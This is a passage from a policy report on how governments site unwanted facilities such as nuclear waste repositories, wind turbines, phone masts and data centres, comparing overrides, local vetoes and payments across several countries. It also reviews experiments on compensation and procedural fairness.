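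They can point to a series of decisions that followed the same pattern. The laboratory became a repository site, parliament dropped surface storage, and the pilot phase is no longer used to decide whether to build. Most recently, the government moved the 2026 inquiry to May without consulting the people involved, although officials had promised residents that it would take place in the autumn. The national committee on nuclear transparency expressed regret and recommended a nationwide inquiry of at least two to three months. The state kept the inquiry local and extended it from 45 days to two months only on 17 May, the day before it opened. The guarantors wrote that the change of date weakened trust, and parliament's assessment office asked the energy minister to explain it.

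In the government's defense, the project had already suffered many delays, and an inquiry held during the summer holidays might not have survived a court challenge, which left only spring or autumn. Supporters of Cigéo also see 30 years of laws, debates and reviews as a democratic process that led naturally to the inquiry. In research interviews, both supporters and opponents said that French nuclear waste policy had become much more open.

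Participation also led to improvements in the project that would not have happened under the closed method of 1987. Citizens' groups worked with the regulator's experts on a scenario in which society breaks down and abandons the repository before it is closed. Contractors' specifications came to reflect neighbours' worries about the building work. The local committee at Bure paid for its own study of what would happen if someone accidentally drilled into the waste 500 years after closure.

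But these gains all concerned how to build Cigéo. When participants asked whether or where to build it, or whether to keep other options open, the decision had usually been made already or was made elsewhere. The guarantors note that consultations about practical details often left no room for this wider argument about society's choices. More meetings could not make up for that, and may have made it worse. Anti-nuclear members of the Bure committee and the head of a pro-nuclear association both complained to Amblard and Salmon about the constant consultations and files thousands of pages long.

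No good survey tracks how opinion around Bure has changed since the 1990s, so it is hard to say how many residents share the opponents' view. Amblard and Salmon found people within about 50 km attentive to the project and most of the country indifferent to it. The guarantors say participation was still meaningful to much of the public, especially on local effects and on who will oversee the site. Participation seems to have kept the trust of people who were willing to accept a repository under good conditions. Many of those who objected to the repository itself saw it as staged, and they had good reason to on the points that mattered most to them.

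## What happened elsewhere when localities were overruled, and when they could refuse?

The communes around Bure never had the power to refuse a repository. The state of Nevada did, but its refusal lasted 106 days. Other governments have also had to place nuclear waste, reactors, wind turbines or phone masts where some residents did not want them. Some overruled the locality, others let it refuse, and South Korea tried both within two years.

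### Yucca Mountain

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to find a site for a deep repository and to start collecting spent fuel from power stations by 31 January 1998. By 1986 the department had narrowed its list to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In December 1987 Congress amended the act, ending the comparison and ordering the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 150 km north-west of Las Vegas. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill". The Speaker of the House of Representatives came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had two of the 435 House seats.

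The law let the chosen state's governor veto the site by submitting a notice of disapproval, which would stop the project unless Congress approved the site within 90 days of session and the president signed the resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2021), President George W. Bush recommended the site on 15 February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it on 8 April. The House overrode Guinn by 306 votes to 117 in May, and the Senate agreed in July after voting 60–39 to take up the question. The one-sentence override, U.S. Congress's *Public Law 107-200* (2002), became law on 23 July.

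Congress had also offered money to the host state if it gave up its right to disapprove the site. Under U.S. Code's *Content of agreements* (2021), the state could receive $10 million a year until the first waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards, with at least a third going to local governments. Nevada had about a million residents in 1987, so the initial payments would have come to roughly $10 per resident a year, and the state never signed an agreement. Nye County, which contains the mountain, was much friendlier to the project, but the veto belonged to the state, most of whose residents lived elsewhere.

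The override removed one obstacle, but the project still needed a licence, water and annual funding from Congress. The Department of Energy applied for the licence in June 2008, ten years after it should have started taking waste. In 2010 Barack Obama's administration stopped the project, largely because Nevada still opposed it. Harry Reid, a Nevadan, was by then the Senate majority leader. Donald Trump asked for money to restart licensing in three successive budgets, and Congress refused each time.

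Nevada's technical objections remain unresolved. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded in 2014 that the Yucca Mountain design would meet safety standards for a million years after closure. They still advised against issuing a construction permit because the Department of Energy lacked the necessary land and water rights, and Nevada controls its own water. The commission would also have had to hold hearings on as many as 300 disputed issues, at a cost of $330 million.

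Power companies sued over the delay because the government had collected their fees without taking their spent fuel. By the end of the 2020 budget year, taxpayers had paid them $8.6 billion, and the department estimated the total could reach $39.2 billion.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes it as unfinished and abandoned. In August, Nevada's two senators announced a bill to rule it out permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*), and this time the White House was also planning to look elsewhere.

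The federal government now asks states to volunteer. In January 2026 it invited them to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make fuel, reprocess it and dispose of the waste, and might include reactors and data centres. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* describes them as voluntary partnerships. According to the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), 26 states sent 28 applications, and in July the department signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho.

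This is far more interest than the federal government ever found for a repository alone, but it may not last. The department promises up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs per campus. None of the five governors mentioned waste in the announcement, and no state has signed a hosting agreement. A governor's signature is also weak evidence that the county that would get the waste agrees.

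States have also blocked projects that localities were willing to host. A group of local governments in New Mexico offered land for a private storage site for spent fuel, and a company proposed another near Andrews, Texas, where its existing waste business had local support. New Mexico sued the federal regulator in 2021, and Texas banned such sites the same year. Neither site has been built.

### Gorleben and Wyhl

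In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony in West Germany, named the village of Gorleben as the site for a reprocessing plant and a waste repository in a salt dome. The village was near the East German border in one of the country's most thinly populated districts. Neither the village nor the district could refuse, though the state and nearby communes received payments.

In March 1979 farmers drove their tractors to Hanover, the state capital. About 100,000 people joined them there, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Albrecht then dropped the reprocessing plant, saying it was safe but politically impossible to build. Engineers kept exploring the salt dome, and in 1980 protesters occupied a drilling site for a month until police removed them.

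The conflict then lasted for decades, because waste kept arriving. From 1995 to 2011 trains brought containers to an interim store at Gorleben, and residents blocked the tracks and roads. In 2010 the authorities deployed nearly 20,000 police for one delivery. When a French village lost its fight against a reactor, construction ended after several years, but each train gave Gorleben's opponents another chance to protest.

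In 2013 the German parliament passed a law to restart the search nationwide. In September 2020 the federal waste company left Gorleben off its list of promising areas because of the site's geology, 43 years after Albrecht had chosen it. The government had spent well over €1 billion there.

Critics had raised similar geological objections since the late 1970s. If they were right, the country had committed itself to a poor site through a closed decision, and police had spent decades defending it. If supporters were right that the salt dome was good enough, local resistance had prevented its use. Either way, a fairer comparison of sites in the 1970s would probably have saved time.

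The new German law still gives no locality a veto. It provides for a comparison of sites on published criteria, regional conferences that can demand a review, and a vote in parliament at each main stage. Officials have abandoned the 2031 target for choosing a site and now expect the search to last until the 2040s or later. We therefore cannot yet tell whether a fairer search without a veto will work better than an imposed site.

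A village vote can be poor evidence of local consent, as it was in Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the Rhine. In January 1975 about 55% of its voters agreed to sell land for a nuclear power station, but farmers and winegrowers from the surrounding villages, and from Alsace across the river, had no vote. In February they occupied the site with supporters from Freiburg. When police removed them, some 28,000 people retook it, and protesters stayed for most of the year.

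A court withdrew the building permit in 1977. A higher court restored it in 1982, but by then the state premier said the plant was no longer urgent, and it was never built. In France, Golfech's neighbours had objected in much the same way to a plant that would bring them little tax revenue, but the state built it.

### Ontario's wind turbines

Nuclear projects frighten people in ways that other projects don't. The Canadian province of Ontario overrode its towns on wind energy, which was far more popular. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontario residents supported wind energy in their own region.

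Ontario's Liberal government wanted to close the province's coal plants. Its Green Energy Act of 2009 offered companies long contracts at a fixed price for renewable power and removed municipal power over where the projects went. Dalton McGuinty, the premier, later told the political scientist Leah Stokes that the province needed "a single, province-wide standard" because even mayors who liked the revenue would send developers elsewhere to avoid trouble with the neighbours. If 1,000 towns all do this, a project worth having does not get built.

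Developers moved quickly, and by 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500 MW of wind power. Only one project failed between 2006 and 2012, for lack of finance. More than 50 groups formed to fight the turbines, and 78 municipalities passed non-binding resolutions against them. Most of the money went to farmers and other landowners who leased their land, so neighbours could hear the turbines without earning anything from them.

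#### Measuring the votes the government lost

Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, used the act as a natural experiment. Researchers normally can't compare towns with and without a wind farm, because towns that accept one differ from towns that refuse. But Ontario towns couldn't refuse, so developers went where the wind was strong and a landowner would sign. Stokes argues that their choice of sites had little to do with how the neighbours voted.

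The study covered the 26 of 107 electoral districts where companies had proposed or built wind farms. These districts contained 6,186 precincts, the small areas around a polling place, with about 350 voters each. By the October 2011 election, 184 precincts had a proposed or working turbine, and 52 of them had a working one. Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed between 2003 and 2011 in those precincts with how it changed in the others. The comparison is valid if the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without turbines. Before most of the projects appeared, the Liberal vote was at similar levels in both groups and changed in similar ways.

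As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where turbines would go. Wind should affect votes only through turbines, so greater vote losses in windier places would support the first result. This method gave similar answers, as did limiting the comparison to rural precincts.

The Liberals lost about 4 to 5 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and about 10 points in those with a working one. The effect reached precincts 3 km away. In a precinct where 175 people voted, the Liberals lost about 8 votes over a proposed turbine and 17 over a working one. Most of the loss came from voters switching parties rather than from new voters. The federal Liberal Party, which had nothing to do with the act, lost little support in the same precincts, so voters seem to have known which party was responsible.

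The Liberals ended the election one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines. Stokes estimates that the party lost 6,050 votes because of the turbines. Spread evenly over the 26 districts, that is about 230 votes each, enough to change only very close results. The losses were surely uneven, but the newspapers probably overstated the turbines' effect.

The study can't isolate the effect of the override. Every municipality in Ontario lost its planning power, including those with no turbines, so Stokes measured how people reacted to turbines they could not refuse. Some of those people might have voted the same way if their council had approved the turbines.

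Stokes worries that such a backlash is a failure of democracy. A small group of angry voters in the right places led politicians to drop a policy that nine in ten people supported. If projects then move to towns with less money and weaker organisation, those towns bear the burden instead. These are serious arguments for overriding local refusal when a policy is this popular.

#### The repeal

After the election the government in effect stopped approving new wind farms. The Liberals won back their majority in 2014 despite the anger near the turbines. But electricity bills kept rising, and critics blamed the act for some of the increase. In the 2018 campaign the Progressive Conservative leader, Doug Ford, promised to repeal it, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Ontario government moves to scrap Green Energy Act*. The Liberals lost heavily, and Ford's government cancelled hundreds of renewable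 energy contracts within months.

The Ontario Ministry of Energy's *Repeal of the Green Energy Act* (2018) describes the end of the province's override of local planning. The act was repealed on 1 January 2019, and municipalities regained their planning power that June. Developers also lost the right to appeal when a council refuses to change its plan or zoning for a renewable project. Only a provincial minister can still appeal. Towns therefore have more power to block wind farms than they have to block many other projects. Existing wind farms kept running.

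The Association of Municipalities of Ontario (2018) thanked the government but pointed out that some of its members wanted renewable projects. Both the provincial takeover and the cancellation of contracts had treated these towns the same as towns that didn't want projects.

Ontario is buying renewable power again, with local support as a condition. In April 2026 the provincial grid operator, the IESO, selected 12 solar and two wind projects (IESO, 2026). Projects within municipalities had needed formal confirmation of municipal support. The average price was 21% lower than in the last large round. The IESO's June guide for municipalities (IESO, 2026) counts 13 signed contracts, only one for wind, and says these will be the first large renewable projects built in the province in a decade.

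The override produced several thousand megawatts of wind power within a few years. It ended after a change of government, and little new wind power followed for ten years. This was partly because Ontario had more electricity than it needed for much of the 2010s.

### Buan and Gyeongju

South Korea's government had been looking for a nuclear waste site since 1986 and had failed everywhere it tried. In July 2003 the head of Buan county, on the west coast, offered the island of Wido without the county council's support, and the government accepted within two weeks. The site would take low- and intermediate-level waste, such as used filters and protective clothing, and also store spent fuel.

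The county government had formally volunteered, but without its residents' consent. Islanders had heard that each household would receive cash, but the national government then ruled this out. Thousands of people demonstrated in Buan for months, and parents kept children out of school. A crowd beat the county head so badly that he was hospitalised, and the government sent thousands of riot police. In February 2004 residents organised their own vote, in which about 72% of the electorate took part and 92% of those voting opposed the site. The government did not recognise the result, but it had given up on Buan by the end of the year.

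A law of March 2005 changed the offer in several ways at once:

- The site would take only low- and intermediate-level waste, and the law barred the spent fuel store from the same place.
- The host would receive 300 billion won, then about $290 million, along with a fee for each drum of waste.
- The state nuclear company would move its head office to the host area.
- No place could become the host without a local referendum.

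Four areas held votes on 2 November 2005, and the one with the highest share of support would win. Gyeongju, an ancient capital that already had reactors on its coast, won with 89.5%, ahead of Gunsan with 84%, Yeongdeok with 79% and Pohang with 67%. The payment came to about $1,000 per Gyeongju resident.

Within two years of the riots, majorities in four places had voted in favour of hosting the repository. The vote doesn't fully explain the change, because the waste was less dangerous than in the Buan plan, the money was larger and more certain, and people in Gyeongju knew the industry. The votes also had faults. Local officials campaigned hard for a yes, and opponents questioned the unusually large numbers of absentee ballots. Gyeongju's residents also voted before they knew how poor the rock was. Builders ran into weak rock and groundwater, and the repository opened in 2015, about five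 years late, but without unrest like that in Buan.

The government did not extend the principle to reactors. In 2014 the city of Samcheok held a vote on a planned nuclear power station, and 85% of those who took part opposed it. Yeongdeok, which had voted for the waste site in 2005, held an unofficial vote on reactors ten years later. There, 92% voted against, but only about a third of the electorate took part. Officials replied that power stations were a national matter on which local votes had no force. A later government cancelled both projects as it turned away from nuclear power. South Korea still has no site for its spent fuel.

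### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden went further than South Korea by putting a municipal veto in their general law. Both had tried a more technical approach first. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, local people opposed the sites that Finnish engineers chose, and the Swedish waste company, SKB, failed to find a community willing to host a site, according to Lehtonen and colleagues.

#### Eurajoki

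Finland's law requires the host municipality's approval before the government and parliament take their decision in principle. The municipality cannot withdraw its approval after that decision. In 1994 parliament banned exports of spent fuel. Posiva, a company owned by the reactor operators, studied four possible sites for the waste and soon concentrated on Eurajoki and Loviisa, which already had nuclear plants.

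Eurajoki's council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament approved the project in 2001 with three votes against. The council had bargained well. Posiva rented a mansion from the municipality for its head office, lent the municipality more than €7 million, and helped it start a business fund and build an ice stadium. The government let municipalities tax nuclear plants at a higher rate after Eurajoki lobbied for the change. By 2010 almost a third of the municipality's tax revenue came from the nuclear industry. Eurajoki also hoped for a new reactor, and parliament approved one in 2002.

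Consent at Eurajoki was less complete than it looks from abroad. The council, not the residents, voted. Posiva negotiated the mansion deal in secret while a public assessment of the four sites was still under way, which a Posiva official later called slightly embarrassing. In 1980 the power company had promised that its waste would not stay in Eurajoki. Few people besides opponents seem to remember this, whereas residents around Bure repeatedly told researchers about promises the state had broken.

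Finland now has a repository with an operating licence, while Yucca Mountain is shut. The local council agreed to host the Finnish repository 26 years before it got that licence, so having a willing host did not make the project quick.

#### Östhammar

Swedish municipalities keep their veto until the last stage of licensing. When SKB looked for municipalities willing to host the repository in the 1990s, residents of Storuman and Malå, in the north, voted against further studies in 1995 and 1997 respectively, and SKB left both. It studied eight municipalities in all, then concentrated on Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which already had nuclear plants and competed for the repository.

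The two municipalities also cooperated, refusing to take part unless SKB agreed on payments before it chose a site. SKB promised them projects worth 2 billion kronor, nearly €200 million. Three-quarters of the money would go to the municipality that lost, because the winner would have the jobs and construction. A national fund that the reactor owners pay into also covered the cost for the municipalities and environmental groups to hire their own experts to check SKB's work.

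SKB chose Östhammar in 2009. Scientists then argued for years about how fast the copper canisters would corrode, and a court held hearings that all sides considered fair. The council gave its final approval in October 2020, voting 38 to 7. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction began in 2025.

Sweden's government can override a municipality's veto for a few kinds of project, including nuclear waste facilities, if the national interest is strong enough. It may not do so if another site is more suitable, or if a suitable site exists in another municipality that would probably accept it. Lehtonen and colleagues report that people in the field consider an override highly unlikely.

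On paper, Nevada and Östhammar had similar rights. Both could refuse, and in both countries the national government could overrule them. But a right to refuse is most useful when the other side has an alternative or knows it will have to do without one. Congress had picked Nevada and closed off other sites 15 years before it asked for the state's consent, so its only option after a refusal was to override it. SKB could leave Storuman and Malå because it had other places to go, and Östhammar knew that SKB badly needed a willing host.

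#### Did the veto produce trust?

Survey results are mixed. In the figures that Lehtonen and colleagues collected, 86% of people around Östhammar trusted that the repository would be safe, compared with 41% in Eurajoki and 78% around Bure, which had no veto. The surveys used different methods, so small differences are not meaningful, but trust in Eurajoki was about half that around Bure.

Trust in the company as a source of information followed a similar order, at 76% around Östhammar, 63% around Bure and 57% in Eurajoki. More people in Eurajoki, 82%, trusted the national safety regulator. Lehtonen and colleagues suggest that Eurajoki left questions of risk to the regulator because the municipality's prosperity depended on the industry. Östhammar instead built its own expertise, and only 61% of its residents trusted the Swedish regulator as a source of information.

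Eurajoki's acceptance therefore rests on taxes and faith in the state, and its residents seem to have agreed to a project that many of them doubt is safe. The veto gave them bargaining power, and nobody there says the government forced them. The decision gained legitimacy because residents accept who made it, but the veto did not by itself make them confident in the repository.

### Phone masts, an override that lasted

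Americans bought mobile phones by the million in the 1990s, and companies needed masts in nearly every town. Many councils delayed or refused them over looks, property values or fear of radiation. Congress dealt with this in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It left towns in charge of zoning for masts but limited what they could do with it:

- They may not ban mobile service, or act in a way that has the same effect.
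- They may not favour one company unreasonably over a competitor.
- They must decide within a reasonable time, and give written reasons based on substantial evidence.
- They may not refuse a mast because of its radio emissions if it meets federal limits.

A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly. In Roswell, Georgia, the council refused a mast of about 33 metres, disguised as a pine tree, after neighbours objected. The city sent the company a refusal letter without reasons, then published minutes containing the reasons 26 days later. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a town may give its reasons in a separate document, but must do so at about the same time as the refusal. Roswell lost because it published its reasons too late, and the Court did not say that towns must accept such masts.

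By the industry's count, the number of cell sites in the United States grew from about 30,000 in 1996 to more than 400,000. Federal regulators tightened the rules by setting deadlines for local decisions, first of 90 and 150 days in 2009, then shorter ones for small 5G antennas in 2018. Cities sued over the 2018 rules and lost on most points in 2020. Presidents and congresses of both parties have kept the 1996 law for thirty years, and no party has won an election on a promise to repeal it.

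The override probably lasted for several reasons, none of which applied to Yucca Mountain. Congress took away only some grounds for refusal, so a council can still hold a hearing or make the company move or disguise a mast. A mast mainly serves the people who live around it, and they notice when the signal is poor. Every town gets masts, so none can say the country singled it out. A company that loses one site can usually find another nearby.

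Residents who fear radiation still come to hearings, where the council has to tell them that it may not consider radiation, their main concern. Lawyers then advise them to object to the effect on the view instead. No survey seems to track whether Americans think Congress was entitled to impose this limit, and few of them know that it did. The law may have lasted as much because people acquiesced to it as because they approved of it.

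### How the choice of cases misleads

The cases people write about appear to favour consent, but they are a poor sample of what governments do. The imposed sites at Yucca Mountain, Gorleben and Buan all failed, and the three municipalities that could refuse all have repositories open, licensed or under construction.

Overrides that provoke a revolt are easier to study than those nobody resists, because a revolt produces books, films and lawsuits, while an unresisted override leaves little more than a permit on file. Suppose governments overrule 100 localities and ten revolt. If researchers count revolts as failures and study all ten, but only one in ten of the quiet cases, their sample will contain ten failures and nine successes. Override will seem to fail more than half the time when it failed once in ten. Phone masts are an example of how many unresisted overrides go unnoticed.

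Accounts of siting by consent often leave out the failures. Those describing Sweden's success rarely mention Storuman and Malå, which refused, and some come from people paid to describe it, since SKB and consulting firms have sold the Swedish method of dialogue abroad. In Britain, a search for a volunteer community to host a repository ended in January 2013, when Cumbria's county council said no although two of its borough councils had said yes. Britain still has no site. Swedish municipalities can also veto wind farms, and in 2021 they blocked more than three-quarters of the turbines that developers proposed.

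The countries with vetoes also differed from the others before anyone chose a site. Lehtonen and colleagues class Finland and Sweden as high-trust societies and France as a society of mistrust. A parliament can more easily give municipalities a veto if it trusts them to be reasonable, so trust may be as much a cause of the veto as a result of it. Eurajoki, Östhammar and Gyeongju had also lived with reactors for decades, and the industry had made Eurajoki (about 9,000 people) and Östhammar (about 22,000) prosperous. Bure had no such history, and Wido was a fishing island.

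Comparing cases within one country avoids some of these problems. Sweden was a high-trust society in the 1980s too, but SKB's search failed until it gave municipalities time, money and the option to withdraw. South Korea, which lacks Nordic levels of trust, found a site two years after Buan. The US government could not open Yucca Mountain, but in 1999 it opened a repository for military waste near Carlsbad, New Mexico, whose leaders had lobbied for it. In each country more than one thing changed, usually including the payment. The cases still suggest that a willing host matters even where trust is low, and that a willing host is often a town that already depends on the industry.

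How long a project takes also matters. A repository takes decades to license and build, and its opponents need to win only once in that time. Turbines and phone masts go up in months, before voters can change the government. Ontario's turbines stayed up after the province repealed its law, while the United States has not built the Yucca Mountain repository even though its law remains in place.

| Case | Who could refuse | What the host was offered | What was built | What happened afterwards |
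|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, US | Nevada, until Congress overrode it in 2002 | $10–20 million a year if it gave up its veto | No repository; project stopped in 2010 | Law still names the site; government now seeks volunteers |
| Gorleben, Germany | Nobody locally | Payments to the state and nearby communes | An exploratory mine and an interim store | Decades of protest; new search from 2013; site dropped in 2020 |
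| Wyhl, Germany | Village could refuse to sell land, but voted 55% in favour | Land sale and expected taxes | Nothing | Neighbours occupied the site; state gave up the plant |
| Ontario, Canada | No municipality after 2009 | Rent to landowners | Turbines, with 5,500 MW under contract by 2011 | Government lost votes near turbines; act repealed; towns regained power in 2019 |
| Buan, South Korea | Nobody, once the county head had applied | Regional aid, but no cash for households | Nothing | Riots; 92% against in an unofficial vote; site abandoned |
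| Gyeongju, South Korea | Voters, in a referendum | 300 billion won, fees and a head office | Repository, open since 2015 | No revolt; state kept control of reactor siting |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Council, until the decision in principle | Property tax, a loan and local projects | Repository, licensed to operate in 2026 | High trust in the regulator, low trust in the repository's safety |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Council, though the state could override it | A quarter of 2 billion kronor | Repository, under construction since 2025 | High trust in the repository's safety |
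| Phone masts, US | Towns, on limited grounds since 1996 | Rent to site owners and better service | More than 400,000 cell sites | Law has lasted thirty years; some local resentment |

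## Do payments or fair procedures make people accept a site they did not want?

Gyeongju's voters accepted a nuclear waste site after the South Korean government offered them both a large payment and a referendum, so the result does not show which persuaded them. Surveys and experiments can vary one factor at a time. In the best-known of them, an offer of money halved the share of people willing to accept nuclear waste.

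### The offer at Wolfenschiessen

In 1993 the nuclear industry wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste in Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people in central Switzerland. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports their survey of 305 residents, 50.8% of whom said they would accept the repository. When the interviewers repeated the question and added that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%.

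The sums were large, starting at about $2,200 a year per person. Interviewers raised the offer for people who refused, up to $8,700, and only one of them changed their mind. A second survey of 206 people elsewhere in Switzerland found a smaller fall in acceptance, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Standard economics predicts the opposite, because a payment should add a reason to say yes without weakening the others. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the payment removed one of those reasons. Many residents had agreed because the waste had to go somewhere and they felt a duty to take their share. The offer led them to consider how much money they would want instead of what they owed their country. Economists call this effect crowding out.

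Suppose a resident puts the harm from the repository at $3,000 a year and feels a duty to accept up to $4,000 of harm. She accepts the repository without payment. If an offer of $2,000 a year removes her sense of duty, she refuses, because the payment is $1,000 less than the harm. An offer of $5,000 should then persuade her, but in Wolfenschiessen higher offers persuaded almost nobody who had refused. Either residents put the harm at more than $8,700 a year, or they weren't weighing the money against the harm at all.

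Offering money may also make people suspect that a site is dangerous. In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), which Bolle contrasts with the crowding-out account, people take a higher price as a sign that they are getting something worse. Villagers might reasonably ask why anyone would pay thousands of dollars a year to the neighbours of a harmless facility. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether a generous offer suggested greater danger, and few said it did, though people may draw that conclusion without noticing.

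Others saw the money as a bribe. Of the residents who turned it down, 83% said they could not be bribed. This explanation fits the failure of the higher offers better than the others do, since someone who objects to being bribed would also object to a larger sum. The interview may have exaggerated the effect, because each person had just given a public-spirited answer and lost nothing by refusing hypothetical money.

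These readings call for different remedies. If people take the money as a warning, the government should explain which harms it is paying for. If they see it as a bribe, the government should avoid bargaining with individuals over the price of their consent. If it displaces their sense of duty, the government needs to know whether they feel any duty to host the facility.

### When payment does help

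Later research on crowding out, most of it on other subjects, is inconclusive. Richard Titmuss (1970) reported that many blood donors stopped giving once they were paid, but lottery tickets and other rewards have since increased donations in several trials. When kindergartens fined parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a fee.

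For unwanted facilities, the form of payment seems to matter. Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002) that public goods such as parks or schools can win more support than cash of the same value. A park also compensates the whole community for a shared loss, without anyone having to accept a cheque. The French tax on nuclear plants had the same advantages, because the money went to the council under a general rule, so no resident had to name a price.

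Payments may be less likely to crowd out a sense of duty for data centres than for nuclear waste, because fewer people seem to feel a duty to accept data centres. Half of Wolfenschiessen had agreed to accept nuclear waste before anyone mentioned money, while much of the American public doubts that the benefits of data centres outweigh their drawbacks. Payments for data centres can still look like bribes.

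### The claim that people accept a fair defeat

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people react to legal procedures. They found that people would let someone else decide a dispute as long as they could present their own side. People also judge a bad outcome less harshly if they think the procedure was fair, which later researchers named the fair process effect.

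Allan Lind and Tom Tyler extended the idea in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people value fair treatment for its own sake, because it shows that the authority respects them as members of the community. The features that matter most in this research are a chance to speak, consistent and unbiased rules, and respectful treatment. If Lind and Tyler are right, a government can overrule a town and keep the town's goodwill by hearing residents properly first. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that officials could use a fair-looking process to win consent to bad decisions.

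Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues tested the idea on nuclear waste in *The Process Matters* (2012). They gave 192 Swiss volunteers, in three groups, 11 descriptions of how the country might choose a repository site. Each description combined a procedure, a rule for picking the site and a national outcome. In the fair procedure, the rules were clear, information was open, affected people took part, and a fund paid for independent experts. In the unfair one, there were no binding rules, officials released information selectively, and the public could only attend panel discussions. The volunteers ranked the descriptions from best to worst, and the researchers calculated how much each feature had affected the rankings.

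| Weight in the ranking | 53 people, mostly students | 56 people outside universities | 83 trainee teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 47% | 48% | 28% |
| Procedure | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| Rule for picking the site | 23% | 18% | 27% |

For the trainee teachers, the researchers reduced the outcome to whether Switzerland would build a repository and whether it would build new reactors, leaving out the renewable energy and electricity imports that the first two groups had also read about. This change can reverse the conclusion about whether procedure matters more than outcome. In the second group, an unfair procedure with the preferred outcome scored slightly higher than a fair procedure with the worst outcome, 4.94 against 4.75. Among the trainee teachers, every description with a fair procedure scored higher than every one with an unfair procedure. Part of the difference may come from the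 method, which tends to give less weight to features with fewer versions.

In the first two groups, using payments to help choose a volunteer site made a description less popular. But the text had told readers that such payments could look like bribery, which may have prompted the objection.

None of the volunteers was judging a site near their own home, and Krütli and colleagues expected nearby residents to give more weight to the outcome. Their study is therefore better evidence about onlookers than about residents, though onlookers' opinion also matters to a government that overrules a town. In slides on later work, Krütli (2015) concluded that clear rules, transparency and useful information mattered more than a chance to speak or a share in the decision, and that a fair procedure was necessary for acceptance but did not guarantee it.

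### Why winning matters more

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) criticized earlier research for relying on people's own judgments of fairness. People who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept the result, but they may think it was fair because they won. The researchers therefore ran 28 experiments in Sweden, varying both the procedure and the result.

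In one experiment, 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's central station said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools. They then read whether the ban had passed and whether a referendum or expert officials had decided it. Using a referendum instead of expert officials raised willingness to accept the decision by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the result they wanted raised it by 0.40.

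The procedure had little effect on acceptance because it worked by making the decision seem fairer, and perceived fairness only partly translated into acceptance. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each full point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378, for an indirect effect of about 0.11. A small opposing effect, probably due to chance, reduced the total further. Winning raised acceptance directly and also raised perceived fairness by 0.196. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got their way judged the procedure fairer.

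The last experiment asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults about a current controversy, whether towns should be able to ban begging. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the local council raised acceptance by 0.02, which could be chance. Getting the decision they wanted raised it by 0.42.

Two of the experiments closely resemble siting disputes. Researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders. When an expert decided how to use the money, letting students discuss the choice first made the procedure seem fairer but barely changed their willingness to accept the result. A government gives residents roughly the same role when it consults a town and then decides for itself.

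In another test, the students voted, but in some classes the researchers broke the rules by favouring the losing side and making the students vote again. Classes whose vote they left alone were more willing to accept the result, by 0.135. This was the largest effect of any change within a given procedure, and it was larger than the effect of adding a discussion.

Esaiasson and colleagues may underrate the effect of fair procedure in siting cases. Most earlier research on fair process concerned decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, and procedure may matter more there than in decisions about general policy. A data centre permit falls between the two because it is a single permit that affects a whole town. But Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist (2008) found in Swiss and American survey experiments that procedure made no difference to people's reactions to issues they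 considered important, and a data centre next door is important to most people.

Esaiasson and colleagues also accept that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many decisions, even if they make little difference in any single one. Their experiments could not measure this because each tested a single decision.

### Experiments and surveys on data centres

In June 2026 the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked more than 3,200 American adults about a data centre in their own area. About 65% opposed it and fewer than one in five supported it. The survey then asked the 2,642 people who did not support it to imagine a company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and how large that rebate would have to be before they would say they supported the project.

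The median answer was $10,000. People with household incomes above $150,000 wanted a median of $50,000, and 22% of all non-supporters would accept nothing below $1 million. If these answers are taken at face value, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from under 20% to nearly 60%, at a cost of $240 million in a median-sized county.

Paying a small host community costs much less. Giving $10,000 to each of Fouju's 650 residents would cost $6.5 million, about 0.01 per cent of the price of the campus there. But the noise and exhaust would reach people outside the village, and paying all of them would cost far more. The question was also about what people would need before saying they supported the project, so someone could take the rebate, say they did and still resent the data centre.

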